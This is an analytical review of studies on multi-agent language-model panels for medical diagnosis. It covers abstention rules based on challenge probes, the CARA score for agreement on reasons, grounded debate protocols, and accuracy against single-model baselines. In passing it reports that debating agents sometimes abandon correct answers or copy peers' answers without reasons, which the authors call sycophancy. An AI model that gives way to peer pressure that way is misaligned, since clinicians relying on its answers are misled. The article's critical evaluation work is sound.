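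Across the three exam sets, the majority abandoned a wrong consensus in 14.0–26.5% of cases and a correct one in 3.3–5.5%. Control runs on MedQA show that the documents caused these reversals. The challenge without documents overturned none of the 746 answers, and unrelated documents overturned 1% of the wrong answers. The right documents with a neutral instruction worked nearly as well as the full probe.

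The stroke case makes the probe look better at correcting answers than it is. On MedQA, the probe overturned 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. Because right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, about two in three of the overturned answers had been right. The probe is therefore better used as a reason to call a doctor than as a way to correct answers.

Wang and colleagues use it that way in ProbeGuard, a rule for deciding when to abstain. For each unanimous question, the rule combines two scores. The first is the share of the eight new answers that keep the consensus after the challenge. The second measures whether the eight original explanations support one another. To calculate it, a separate language model takes the concluding statements of each pair of explanations and estimates whether each follows from the other. The idea is that explanations based on real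 knowledge should cite the same mechanism, while those based on a shared misconception may each cite a different one. The combined scores had an AUROC of 68.5 on MedQA's unanimous questions, where the votes alone score exactly 50. The rule scores initially divided questions by how strongly the samples agreed over all the rounds, and it sends questions that never reached agreement straight to a doctor.

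The rule then needs a cut-off above which the system may answer. A hospital picks a maximum error rate, say 15%, and supplies questions with known answers. The software tries twenty cut-offs and tests whether the number of errors above each one is so low that it would be very unlikely if the true error rate were above 15%. If 200 of the hospital's questions clear a cut-off, a true error rate of 15% would produce about 30 wrong answers, and the cut-off passes only if there are 15 or fewer. The software uses the most permissive cut-off that passes. With at least 95% probability, the true error rate then stays under the chosen maximum, provided that future questions resemble the ones the hospital supplied.

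With a maximum error rate of 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. This limit was lenient, since the error rate over all the unanimous questions was already 13.4%. With a 10% limit, ProbeGuard could not certify any of them until the researchers gave it more calibration questions, after which it answered 22%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the question set. Emergency medicine had the least reliable unanimous answers of the 11 specialties that Wang and colleagues list, with 26% wrong among 42 questions. Of the emergency answers that the rule let through, 19% were still wrong, above the 15% maximum.

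## Studies that compare the reasons behind a shared answer

Two agents can give the same answer for reasons that cannot both be true. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), Wang and Yang illustrate this with a schematic example rather than a real run. A patient's heart beats slowly enough to cause symptoms, and three agents recommend atropine, the correct first drug. In one agent's explanation, atropine stimulates β1 receptors. In another's, it blocks M2 receptors, and in the third's, it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase.

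Only the M2 explanation is right. The vagus nerve slows the heart by releasing acetylcholine, which acts on M2 receptors, and atropine blocks those receptors. Stimulating β1 receptors also speeds up the heart, but that is how drugs such as dobutamine work. Inhibiting acetylcholinesterase would let acetylcholine build up and slow the heart further, so an agent that believed this explanation should have advised against atropine.

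The wrong explanations could harm a different patient. Surgeons cut the heart's vagus nerve supply during a transplant, so atropine usually does not speed up a slow transplanted heart, but a drug that stimulates β1 receptors still does. The agent that confuses the two mechanisms would probably recommend atropine again, and the unanimous vote on the earlier patient would not have revealed its error.

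### How CARA scores two explanations

A program can compare answer letters directly, but agents give their reasons as free text. Wang and Yang's measure, CARA (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment), compares the texts in five steps:

1. It keeps only the agents that chose the majority answer. If no two agents share an answer, the question gets no score.
2. It splits each explanation into steps, using numbered or bulleted points where the agent wrote them and sentences where it did not.
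3. It compares each step from one agent with each step from another. A language model turns every step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity between two lists gives a score of at most 1.
4. Another model, trained to detect contradictions between sentences, checks the same pair. If it estimates the chance of a contradiction at more than 70%, the pair's score becomes −1.
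5. Each step keeps its best score against the other agent's steps. CARA averages these scores in both directions and over all pairs of agreeing agents, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose agents A and B each write two steps about atropine. The similarity scores here are invented.

| | B1: Atropine is the first choice | B2: It stimulates β1 receptors |
|---|---|---|
| **A1: Atropine comes first** | 0.90 | 0.60 |
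| **A2: It blocks M2 receptors** | 0.60 | −1 (similarity 0.80, but a contradiction) |

Step A1 still matches B1 at 0.90. Step A2 contradicts B2, so its best remaining match is B1, at 0.60. B's steps also score 0.90 and 0.60, so the average is 0.75 and the rescaled score is 0.875. Without the contradiction check, A2 and B2 would have matched at 0.80, and the final score would have been 0.925. The agents' complete disagreement about how the drug works therefore lowers the score by only 0.05.

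The published results show the same weakness. In the first round on one question set, Wang and Yang's software marked about 10% of matched steps as contradictions. CARA's combined score was 0.895, and similarity alone would have given 0.90, so the score almost entirely measures how similar the texts are.

Wang and Yang also report a contradiction rate, the share of best-matched steps that contradict each other. In the example, it is 50% if each step is matched to the most similar one. Their printed formula would give zero, because it picks the highest-scoring match and so never picks a pair scored −1 when another is available. The reported rates fit matching by similarity better, since the combined score would have been about 0.81 if 10% of steps had counted as −1.

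### What ordinary debate did to the reasons

Wang and Yang tested Qwen 2.5 72B on 500 four-option questions from MedQA and 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, each with three to ten options and a list of reasoning steps written by experts. They repeated the MedThink-Bench test on 100 questions with Llama 3.3 70B. Both are open models released in 2024.

Three agents answered each question separately, read the other two agents' full answers, and answered again. In a control condition, three agents voted without debate. All agents had the same role, "You are a medical specialist", so any differences between their reasons came from random word choice rather than from different specialties.

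The table gives the results for Qwen. Similarity and the combined score have a maximum of 1.

| | MedQA: similarity | MedQA: contradictions | MedQA: combined | MedThink-Bench: similarity | MedThink-Bench: contradictions | MedThink-Bench: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 0.801 | 10.8% | 0.895 | 0.801 | 16.1% | 0.895 |
| Ordinary debate, before | 0.801 | 10.4% | 0.895 | 0.801 | 14.4% | 0.896 |
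| Ordinary debate, after | 0.787 | 3.5% | 0.892 | 0.769 | 5.4% | 0.881 |
| Grounded debate, before | 0.835 | 11.7% | 0.912 | 0.836 | 13.7% | 0.912 |
| Grounded debate, after | 0.912 | 9.8% | 0.952 | 0.914 | 12.7% | 0.953 |

Ordinary debate made the agents contradict each other less, but it also made their reasoning less similar. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion.

The size of the change is reported as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The combined score after ordinary debate was lower than the independent voters' by a *d* of 0.08 on MedQA, which could be chance, and 0.30 on MedThink-Bench. With Llama it was lower by a *d* of 1.32. The scores vary so little between questions that a drop from 0.895 to 0.881 produces a *d* of 0.30.

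Wang and Yang suggest that agents under pressure to revise either delete disputed claims without replacing them with shared ones, or adopt another agent's answer without its reasons. A simpler explanation is that the prompts changed between rounds. The first-round question ended with an instruction to think step by step, while the second-round message only asked the agent to use the other answers as additional information and give its own answer. This may have led to shorter replies, which contain fewer claims to contradict or match. On 100 MedThink-Bench questions, 5% of the agents on the winning side wrote no reasoning steps after debate. Wang and Yang consider this a sign of sycophancy, but the agents may have been following the instruction. The study had no condition in which agents answered the second prompt without seeing their peers' work.

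Debate also lowered coverage of the experts' reasoning steps on MedThink-Bench, from 88.8% for the independent voters before any debate to 80.2% for the agents after ordinary debate. Shorter answers could explain this drop too.

### The questions that dropped out

The evidence that contradictions fell is much weaker than the evidence that similarity fell, because many questions have no score after debate. The share without a score rose from 0.4% to 15.2% on MedQA and from 5.6% to 14.2% on MedThink-Bench. The missing questions are probably harder than the rest, so survivorship bias may lower contradictions among the remaining ones even if debate has no effect.

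Wang and Yang tested how much the missing questions could matter by counting each one as completely contradictory. This raised the contradiction rate after debate to 18.2% on MedQA and 18.8% on MedThink-Bench, above the independent voters' rates. The true rates must lie between these and the reported ones, so it is unclear whether debate reduced contradictions.

They made the same check on the combined score by giving each missing question 0.50. Debate still scored below independent voting, as it was bound to, because adding low scores can only lower debate's average. A harder test would give the missing questions high scores. To bring debate level with independent voting, those scores would have to average about 0.98 on MedThink-Bench, which is implausible, and 0.91 on MedQA, where the difference was already negligible.

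It is also unclear why so many questions dropped out. Wang and Yang attribute this to three-way splits and conclude that debate creates disagreement, but Nguyen Van and colleagues found that consultation made panels more unanimous on the same exam set. Wang and Yang's accuracy figure doesn't fit that explanation well either. If the 76 missing MedQA questions counted as wrong, the reported 84.2% accuracy after debate would mean the panel was right on 421 of the other 424. More likely, the accuracy figure leaves out the missing questions, or some of them had a majority answer but no usable reasoning steps.

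### The Grounded Debate Protocol

Wang and Yang then changed the prompts to make agents state their reasons. In their Grounded Debate Protocol, every reasoning step has a claim and a ground, which is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the second round, each agent also states whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends the other agents' claims. An agent that disagrees must give its own ground. The prompt also tells agents not to change their answers just because others disagree. The protocol needs no additional model calls and makes the answers about 9% longer.

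Wang and Yang illustrate the difference with a patient whose fasting blood glucose is 140 mg/dL on two occasions. In the ordinary debate, one agent considers metformin appropriate given "the clinical picture" and agrees with its colleague's reasoning, while the colleague supports metformin because of the first agent's analysis. Neither cites a medical fact beyond the raised glucose. In the grounded version, both agents make statements that a doctor could check. One cites the diagnostic threshold for diabetes, 126 mg/dL on two occasions, and the other cites guidelines that recommend metformin as the first drug.

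Compared with ordinary debate, the protocol raised the combined score by a *d* of 1.43 on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink-Bench and 1.99 with Llama. On MedQA, the claim-and-ground format accounted for a *d* of 0.62 before any debate, and the debate with stances added 1.51.

The gain does not mean that the agents reasoned better, because an agent that must respond to each of its colleagues' claims will repeat many of their words, which raises similarity whether or not it understands the claims. When Wang and Yang removed the labels "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the text, the effect shrank by only 6 to 10%, but the repeated claims were still there. A better sign is that GPT-4o, rating 50 pairs in total, scored the grounded explanations 4.86 out of 5 for alignment, compared with 4.50 for ordinary debate.

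The panels' answers became no more accurate. These are the shares of questions that the majority answered correctly:

| | Independent votes | Ordinary debate | Grounded debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| MedThink-Bench, Qwen | 41.5% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| MedThink-Bench, Llama (100 questions) | 49.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% |

Grounded debate came last in every row, though none of the differences is statistically significant. The protocol may slightly reduce accuracy or have no effect on it, but the figures are no evidence that agents with more similar explanations are more often right.

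Wang and Yang also used fixed rules to sort the 50 correct answers with the lowest combined scores under each protocol into types of failure. In 23 of the 50 MedQA cases under ordinary debate, and none under grounded debate, they found "complementary reasoning", where the agents took different paths that did not contradict each other. Wang and Yang class this as a severe failure and count its disappearance as a success. But a hospital that asks several specialists for an opinion wants them to notice different things, so removing complementary reasoning could make a panel less useful.

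Among the lowest-scoring cases, contradictory premises rose from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink-Bench. Wang and Yang argue that the format exposes conflicts that vague text would hide. In one grounded case, about a man in shock from severe bleeding, two of the three agents first wrote that the resistance of his blood vessels falls, when it rises to maintain blood pressure. Both corrected themselves within the same answer and chose the right treatment. A doctor who reads such a log can find the mistake, which may be the protocol's most practical benefit.

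### Does the score measure agreement on reasons?

Three medically trained people rated how well the reasoning matched in 50 pairs of agreeing agents, without knowing the CARA scores. The raters agreed closely, never differing by more than one point on the five-point scale. Their average rating had a correlation of only 0.26 with the combined score, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. The correlation with similarity alone was slightly higher, at 0.31. The correlation with the contradiction rate was 0.14, so pairs with more contradictions received, if anything, slightly higher ratings, whereas a useful measure of contradiction should correlate negatively with the ratings.

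Part of the weakness comes from the sample, because all 50 pairs had combined scores between 0.76 and 0.98, and items that barely differ are hard to rank. But the ratings suggest that incompatible reasons are uncommon. The average was about 4.5, and a 4 meant that the agents shared core reasoning and key facts. If the atropine pattern were common in these debates, the raters should have given many more low scores.

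CARA scores can stay high even when agents openly disagree. Wang and Yang scored 30 pairs of agents that had chosen different answers, and the combined scores were between 0.83 and 0.95, about the same as for agents that agreed. GPT-4o gave the same pairs only 2 or 3 out of 5. Wang and Yang reply that CARA is designed for agents that share an answer and that explanations of the same case share vocabulary. But a measure that can't detect a disagreement about the diagnosis is unlikely to detect one about the mechanism. ProbeGuard compares only concluding statements because full explanations share so many words that disagreements in logic are hidden. Even then, Wang and colleagues report that the mutual support among explanations separated right from wrong unanimous answers with an AUROC of only 59 to 61.

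### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4o mini and MedGemma-27B, to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the main clinical concepts behind each answer. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but only 9% of the concepts that either model cited were cited by both. An agent's explanation may also differ from whatever led it to the answer.

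Much of this apparently large gap between answers and reasons is noise. When Bolla and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3 to 14%, depending on the model. We should not expect the lists from two different models to overlap more than repeated lists from the same model.

Bolla and colleagues then deleted each cited concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23% of the concepts. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o mini cited both the facial features and the vessel, but deleting the facial features did not change its answer, while deleting the vessel did.

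They interpret the unused concepts as reasons that the model added after the fact, and some probably were. But a correct diagnosis often has several supporting clues and should still hold without any one of them. A doctor would still diagnose pneumonia in the stroke patient if the notes left out the fever. That may also be why correct answers changed less often (21% of concepts) than wrong ones (40%).

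In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 200 explanations of rare cases and found that some contained the correct diagnosis in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Comparing explanations therefore shows whether agents wrote compatible arguments, but not whether they relied on them.

### When different reasons are a good sign

A shared answer can be reliable even when the reasons behind it have low similarity. One persona might attribute the stroke patient's pneumonia to *Staphylococcus aureus* because the infection began late in his hospital stay, and another because a sputum sample shows clusters of round, Gram-positive bacteria. Together, these reasons make a stronger case than either alone. If instead one persona placed the pneumonia in the left lung and the other in the right, at least one would be wrong, and *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals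 risks of false consensus* counts it as a failure when a coordinator overlooks such a conflict. A similarity score could be low in both cases.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that agents can give different reasons for the answers people disagree about least. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five agents decide whether to remove online comments. The agents ran on the same model but had different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free speech. The researchers compared the agents' decisions with disagreement among people who had rated the same 600 comments, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Human disagreement was lowest, at 0.35, where the agents reached the same decision with dissimilar explanations. It was 0.64 where both the decisions and the explanations were similar, though only 24 comments fell into that group.

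A comment that both a free-speech agent and a harm-prevention agent would remove is probably an easy case, which would explain the result. That finding does not transfer directly to diagnosis, because human disagreement about offensive comments is not the same as a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), a follow-up on 1,000 comments, cautions that agreement reached through different explanations does not by itself show that a decision would hold up with other models. Its similarity scores also compare written text and do not directly measure the reasoning behind it.

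Doctors also reach the same verdict from different evidence. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) studied six examiners who independently judged whether 149 lumps in the parotid gland, a salivary gland near the ear, were benign or malignant. The researchers fitted a simple decision tree to each examiner's judgements. Some trees relied mainly on whether the patient had had a tumour before, others on how sharp the lump's edge looked, and others on both. These trees approximate the judgements and cannot show what an examiner was thinking.

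The examiners disagreed more about the verdict, and made more mistakes, when they had described a lump's appearance differently. For a panel of personas, this suggests first comparing the findings each agent reports, which a doctor can check against the scan, and then the wording of their arguments. This would not catch every error, as the examiners' verdicts were unanimous and wrong in four of the 149 cases.

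## Accuracy tests against single models

Panels could still be worth running if they make fewer errors than a single model, even if their votes and stated reasons are poor indicators of those errors. Studies disagree about whether they do, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, the simpler method run on the same cases for comparison.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline that uses the least computation is one direct reply from the same model. Step-by-step prompting also uses one reply, but the model is told to write out its reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency collects several replies and takes a vote among them. Panels usually use far more computation than one reply. The panels that Bokov and colleagues ran on difficult published cases read and wrote an average of about 107,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per case, even with free-form reports.

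Extra replies can raise accuracy even if the personas contribute nothing. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and its errors on repeated attempts are independent. A majority of three attempts is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. A panel of five specialists that scored 80% would beat a single reply by ten points but do worse than a majority vote among five plain copies of the model. In practice, copies share many of their errors, so voting gains less, but a fair test still has to give the single model a similar number of attempts. When Nguyen Van and colleagues did so on exam questions, their panel beat self-consistency (a vote over one model's repeated answers) in only one of six combinations.

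Bokov and colleagues point out that multi-agent systems usually differ from single models in more than the number of replies. A multi-agent system may also have longer prompts, a coordinator that merges the answers, and access to reference material, so a higher score doesn't show that the discussion caused it.

### The case for panels

*AI Agents in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 systematic review of twenty studies, found that the agent system was more accurate than its underlying model in every study. *AI agents in clinical practice*, a 2026 evidence map, concludes that multi-agent designs consistently outperform standalone models. However, neither review isolates the effect of specialist panels. The systematic review's most striking figure, a median gain of 53 percentage points, comes from single agents that could call software tools.

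The best early evidence for a panel comes from Multi-Agent Conversation, in which four doctor agents discuss a case under a supervisor. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports that, on 302 rare-disease cases, the panel's first-choice diagnosis was right in 34.11% (about 103 cases), compared with 19.65% (about 59) for GPT-4 alone and 16.23% for GPT-3.5. The panel also ran on GPT-4, according to *CPS-Net (Collaborating Physicians in Silico Network)*, so a stronger model does not explain the gain.

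The developers also found that the multi-agent system beat step-by-step prompting and self-consistency, so extra attempts probably do not explain the whole gain. The task may have favored multiple agents, because a rare disease can have hundreds of plausible alternatives and the model gets no list of options. Another agent can suggest a disease that the first would not have considered.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, and it missed the diagnosis in four out of five of these cases. A later study with stronger models reused the same conversation protocol and found much smaller gains.

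### A panel from three companies

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, tested whether a panel does better when its doctors are models from different companies. They used OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Three doctor agents take turns reading the whole conversation and submitting a ranked list of diagnoses with brief reasons. A supervisor, o4-mini in the main runs, comments on the lists, ends the discussion when the lists have settled or after 13 turns, and writes the final list.

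Yuan and colleagues removed the specialist roles so that any difference between panels would come from the models. On rare diseases, for example, every doctor agent received the same instruction to act as a rare-disease specialist. The study therefore tests the effects of discussion and of mixing models, not of specialist personas.

The cases were nearly 500 patients with rare diseases from RareBench and 165 complex 2024 case reports from DiagnosisArena. Each method listed ten diagnoses per RareBench case and five per DiagnosisArena case. The table shows how often the right diagnosis came first and how often it appeared anywhere on the list.

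| | RareBench: first | RareBench: in top ten | DiagnosisArena: first | DiagnosisArena: in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, one reply | 31.8% | 53.1% | 32.1% | 46.1% |
| Gemini, one reply | 37.6% | 56.4% | 20.0% | 31.5% |
| Claude, one reply | 29.4% | 55.4% | 19.4% | 29.7% |
| Panel of three o4-mini agents | 32.7% | 52.3% | 35.8% | 47.9% |
| Panel of three Gemini agents | 36.6% | 51.9% | 33.9% | 44.2% |
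| Panel of three Claude agents | 33.3% | 57.1% | 32.7% | 45.5% |
| Panel with one of each | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% | 49.1% |

The mixed panel scored highest in every column, but some of its leads were very small. Its first diagnosis on DiagnosisArena was right for 60 patients, compared with 59 for the panel of three o4-mini agents and 53 for o4-mini alone. On RareBench, its first diagnosis beat Gemini's single reply by 1.7 points, and the results for RareBench's three subsets add up to an even smaller lead of about five patients. The clearest gain was in the longer list, where the mixed panel included the right disease about five points more often than any single model, which would help a doctor decide which diseases to test for.

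Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to the models knowing different things. For one patient with a small jaw, a cleft palate and gaps in the ribs, o4-mini alone proposed common explanations for the jaw and palate but missed cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disorder that also explains the ribs. The mixed panel found it. In that patient's RareBench subset, the smallest with 40 patients, the mixed panel listed the right disease for 26 patients, compared with 19 for Gemini alone, 17 for Claude and 11 for o4-mini.

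The o4-mini and Gemini panels also tended to get different patients right in this subset. Of the patients that at least one of them got right, both got only 27% right, compared with 75% for the Gemini and Claude panels. Yuan and colleagues conclude that o4-mini, though the weakest of the three models, made the mixed panel useful there because its strengths were different.

Panels made of copies of one model were not reliably more accurate than that model alone. On RareBench, the Gemini panel's list included the right disease 4.5 percentage points less often than Gemini's single reply. Yuan and colleagues suggest that identical agents reinforce one another's mistakes or abandon a correct first idea, which fits the vote-tracking experiments. A mixed panel can also lose correct answers. In another subset, it listed the right disease for 68 of 88 patients, the same number as the o4-mini panel,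 because Gemini and Claude outvoted o4-mini on some patients that o4-mini had diagnosed correctly.

### What the supervisor may have contributed

Another possible explanation for the DiagnosisArena results is that o4-mini, which supervised every panel and wrote every final list, used its own judgement. Gemini and Claude were each right about 20% of the time alone, while panels of three Gemini agents or three Claude agents were right about a third of the time. But o4-mini scored 32% on its own, so part of the apparent gain from discussion may have come from using a better model. Discussion among copies of the same model produced no such gain on RareBench.

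Yuan and colleagues tested other supervisors only on the subset of 40 patients. Three o4-mini doctors put the right disease first in 15% of cases under an o4-mini supervisor, 22.5% under Claude and 32.5% under Gemini. The mixed panel's accuracy varied less, at 40%, 42.5% and 40%, and it led under all three supervisors. This is good evidence for mixing models on these cases, although the difference between 40% and 42.5% is one patient.

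The main judge of the answers was o4-mini, a model from the same company. Yuan and colleagues checked its grading with a separate program that matches each diagnosis to a standard disease name. The mixed panel still came first, with 23.0% of its first diagnoses right on RareBench, compared with 21.4% for Gemini alone.

The study did not test having the three models write separate lists and a program merge them. Earlier studies that Yuan and colleagues cite found that pooling answers from different companies' models, with no discussion, beat the individual models. The mixed panel's gain could therefore come from having three sources of candidate diagnoses. The conversation may add little to the gain or even reduce it, as it did in Nguyen Van and colleagues' mixed panel.

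### MedAgentBoard and stronger single-model baselines

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBoard*, compared panels with several kinds of single-model prompting and with older, purpose-built programs. Their tests covered medical questions with and without images, plain-language summaries, predictions from hospital records, and data analysis. The table gives accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets: MedQA, PubMedQA (research abstracts), PathVQA (pathology images) and VQA-RAD (radiology images). Every agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen-VL-Max interpreted the images, except in ReConcile, which combines different models.

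| | MedQA | PubMedQA | PathVQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct reply | 77.5% | 80.6% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Several direct replies, with a vote | 77.7% | 81.2% | 66.4% | 67.5% |
| One step-by-step reply | 87.3% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| Several step-by-step replies, with a vote | 89.9% | 83.4% | 74.5% | 69.6% |
| MedAgents | 85.3% | 83.9% | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| ColaCare, a simulated team meeting | 84.7% | 83.5% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
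| MDAgents | 78.8% | 77.2% | 72.3% | 67.9% |
| ReConcile | 78.0% | 77.9% | 49.0% | 70.5% |
| Best purpose-built program | 36.6% | 70.4% | 91.4% | 89.1% |

On MedQA, whether MedAgents outperforms a single model depends on the baseline. It scored nearly eight points higher than a direct reply, but two points lower than one step-by-step reply and almost five points lower than a vote among several such replies. Much of its gain over a direct reply probably comes from the specialists writing out their analyses, which a single agent can also do.

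Each set had only 200 questions, so each MedQA figure has a standard error of about two and a half points, and the five-point gap between MedAgents and the best single-model method could partly be luck. The results are better evidence that panels have no large advantage than that they do worse than single models. They also make it hard to rely on developers' own tests. MDAgents had outperformed its rivals on seven of ten tasks in its developers' evaluation, but here it barely improved on a direct reply to the exam questions.

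Panels did best on the radiology images, where MedAgents beat the strongest single-model method by 7.6 points. A second look may be more useful when the first description of an image can be wrong. Even so, a program trained on medical images beat MedAgents by 12 points. On PubMedQA questions that required a free-form answer, one direct reply scored 91.2 out of 100 with a language-model judge, while the best panel scored 81.7.

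Zhu and colleagues then had the models predict from hospital records which of 200 patients would die before discharge. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which here is the chance that a patient who died received a higher risk score than one who survived. DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.9 alone, 81.5 with MedAgents and 82.9 with ColaCare. GPT-4o scored 86.0 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 84.0, each with a single reply. Changing the model could therefore improve predictions more than building a panel. All of these scores were well below the 94.3 of AdaCare, a neural network trained on such records.

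Multi-agent systems had a clearer advantage in data analysis. On 12 tasks that required building a predictive model from Covid patients' records, the multi-agent system OpenManus succeeded on five, while a single model succeeded on one and produced no result on six. But these systems can run and correct code, and they split the work into stages instead of giving several specialists the same case. Nine agents that divided up the writing of plain-language summaries did not consistently beat a single model.

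### Hospital notes

Exam questions state the relevant facts neatly, while hospital notes are long, abbreviated and sometimes contradictory. If specialist personas notice different things, they should have more opportunity to help with notes. Lee and colleagues tested this with 420 notes. They removed the doctor's assessment and plan and used only notes whose remaining text did not name the diagnosis, so the model had to infer it.

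The manager and five specialists judged each of the three problems separately. The baseline was one step-by-step reply from the same model, Llama-3-70B.

| Problem | Patients who had it | Found by one reply | Found by the panel | False alarms, one reply | False alarms, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 92 | 26 | 26 | 49 | 42 |
| Acute kidney injury | 134 | 80 | 83 | 86 | 89 |
| Sepsis | 129 | 96 | 99 | 78 | 82 |
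| All three | 355 | 202 | 208 | 213 | 213 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the panel outperformed the single model. The panel's average F1 score across the three kinds of problem was 0.502, compared with 0.493 for the single model. F1 combines the share of a system's alarms that are correct with the share of true problems it finds. The panel found six more of the 355 problems than the single model did, and raised the same number of false alarms. It missed 147 problems, including 66 of the 92 cases of heart failure.

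That is a small gain for at least five specialist replies per decision, plus the manager's calls to choose the team. The software also chose words with some randomness, so a second run of either method could shift the totals by a few patients. Lee and colleagues tried three other ways of assembling the team, and one of those did better in some runs and for some diseases. They did not run the natural comparison, a vote among five plain replies.

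### Patients after aortic surgery

*A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* has a cleaner comparison, though the task is predicting risk rather than diagnosis. The agents predict which patients would have a stroke, brain haemorrhage, paraplegia or coma after surgery for a torn aorta. The surgeon, anaesthetist and neurologist agents each give a probability, then discuss it until their estimates are within 0.1 of one another or they reach 17 rounds. The supervisor then reports the average.

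The baseline was the surgeon agent alone, using the same model and patient data. The researchers ran both versions with and without a statistical summary of 533 earlier patients, showing how patients with complications had differed from the rest. They tested both versions on 230 patients, 30 of whom had complications, and then on 120 later patients, 19 of whom did. The table gives the AUROC for predicting complications.

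| | GPT-5: surgeon alone | GPT-5: panel | DeepSeek-V3: surgeon alone | DeepSeek-V3: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 patients, no summary | 70.3 | 78.4 | 65.3 | 74.6 |
| 230 patients, with summary | 81.3 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| 120 later patients, no summary | 71.7 | 75.3 | 66.2 | 73.7 |
| 120 later patients, with summary | 78.8 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 80.1 |

The panel scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few complications, the study could easily have missed a real gain of three or four points. The consistent direction is mildly encouraging, but the comparisons reuse the same patients, so they are not independent.

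Repeated sampling probably does not explain the pattern for GPT-5. When the researchers asked it for the same patient's risk five times, its highest and lowest estimates differed by only about 0.04 to 0.05 on average. If the panel's gain is real, it more likely comes from the added roles or the discussion. The baseline can't separate these two explanations, because a surgeon agent's role centres on anatomy and surgical factors, and a single prompt that also asked about blood flow and the state of the brain might have done as well as three agents.

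The statistical summary helped more than the panel did. On the first group, the summary raised the score of GPT-5's surgeon agent from 70.3 to 81.3, and adding the panel raised it by another 2.9 points. The study found a significant improvement (*P* = .006) by comparing the panel plus the summary with the surgeon agent alone, so it attributes to the panel a gain that came mostly from the summary.

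A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, scored 78.6 on the same patients. When the researchers reduced the data to the 15 most useful variables, the random forest scored 83.1 and the best GPT-5 panel scored 81.2. They suggest that specialists have less to add when there is less information to discuss.

### Why the results clash

Much of the conflict among results comes from differences in the task. Panels look best when the model must produce a list of rare diseases or re-examine an image, and weakest on text questions with a short list of options. They may also suit tasks that require gathering information. *MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a system that must question a simulated patient before making a diagnosis. Consultation among its agents improved accuracy by 10.3% over the baseline and closed about half of the gap to a system that had the full case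 from the start. In such tasks, another agent can suggest a question that brings in a new fact.

Some gains that reviews credit to multi-agent systems come from dividing up work. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy* (2026), a coordinator gave each of up to 80 tasks, such as finding a fact in a record or calculating a dose, to a separate agent. With 80 tasks, the agents were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a single agent that handled all 80 together. They also used up to 65 times fewer tokens, because no agent had to read the others' material. A specialist panel instead gives every agent the whole case.

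The gain from using multiple agents also depends on the strength of the model. GPT-4 gained about 14 points from Multi-Agent Conversation, while the newer models in Yuan and colleagues' RareBench test gained at most four from a panel of copies, and Gemini lost one. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes a similar pattern in AMIE, Google's medical dialogue system. Its two agents, guideline matching and special training greatly improved results with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, but stronger models did not need them. A model that reasons at length before it answers may do internally some of what the panel did for GPT-4. The pattern does not always hold. ICT&health's *Benchmark compares new AI reasoning for clinical decisions* reports no clear winner between multi-agent systems and reasoning models, and some further gain from combining them.

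Combining models from different companies is not enough to beat a single model either. On the text questions, ReConcile combined DeepSeek-V3 with two of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of them built for images, and scored nine points lower on MedQA than a single step-by-step reply from DeepSeek-V3. Yuan and colleagues' three models were closer in strength on rare diseases, and each could solve cases that the others missed. A weaker model can help a panel if it has knowledge the others lack, but its wrong answers also enter the discussion.

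*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested two general agent systems, OpenManus and Manus, on simulated consultations and medical questions. According to a summary by Bokov and colleagues, the systems were moderately more accurate than standalone models but used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

### Models from the second half of 2026

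Bokov and colleagues' October 2026 study is the most informative test with recent models, though it scores the quality of whole medical reports, not just whether the diagnosis is right. They ran panels on 190 published cases with eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol. A language-model judge, calibrated against the ratings of six physicians, gave each report 0 to 3 points on criteria such as factual accuracy, reasoning and safety.

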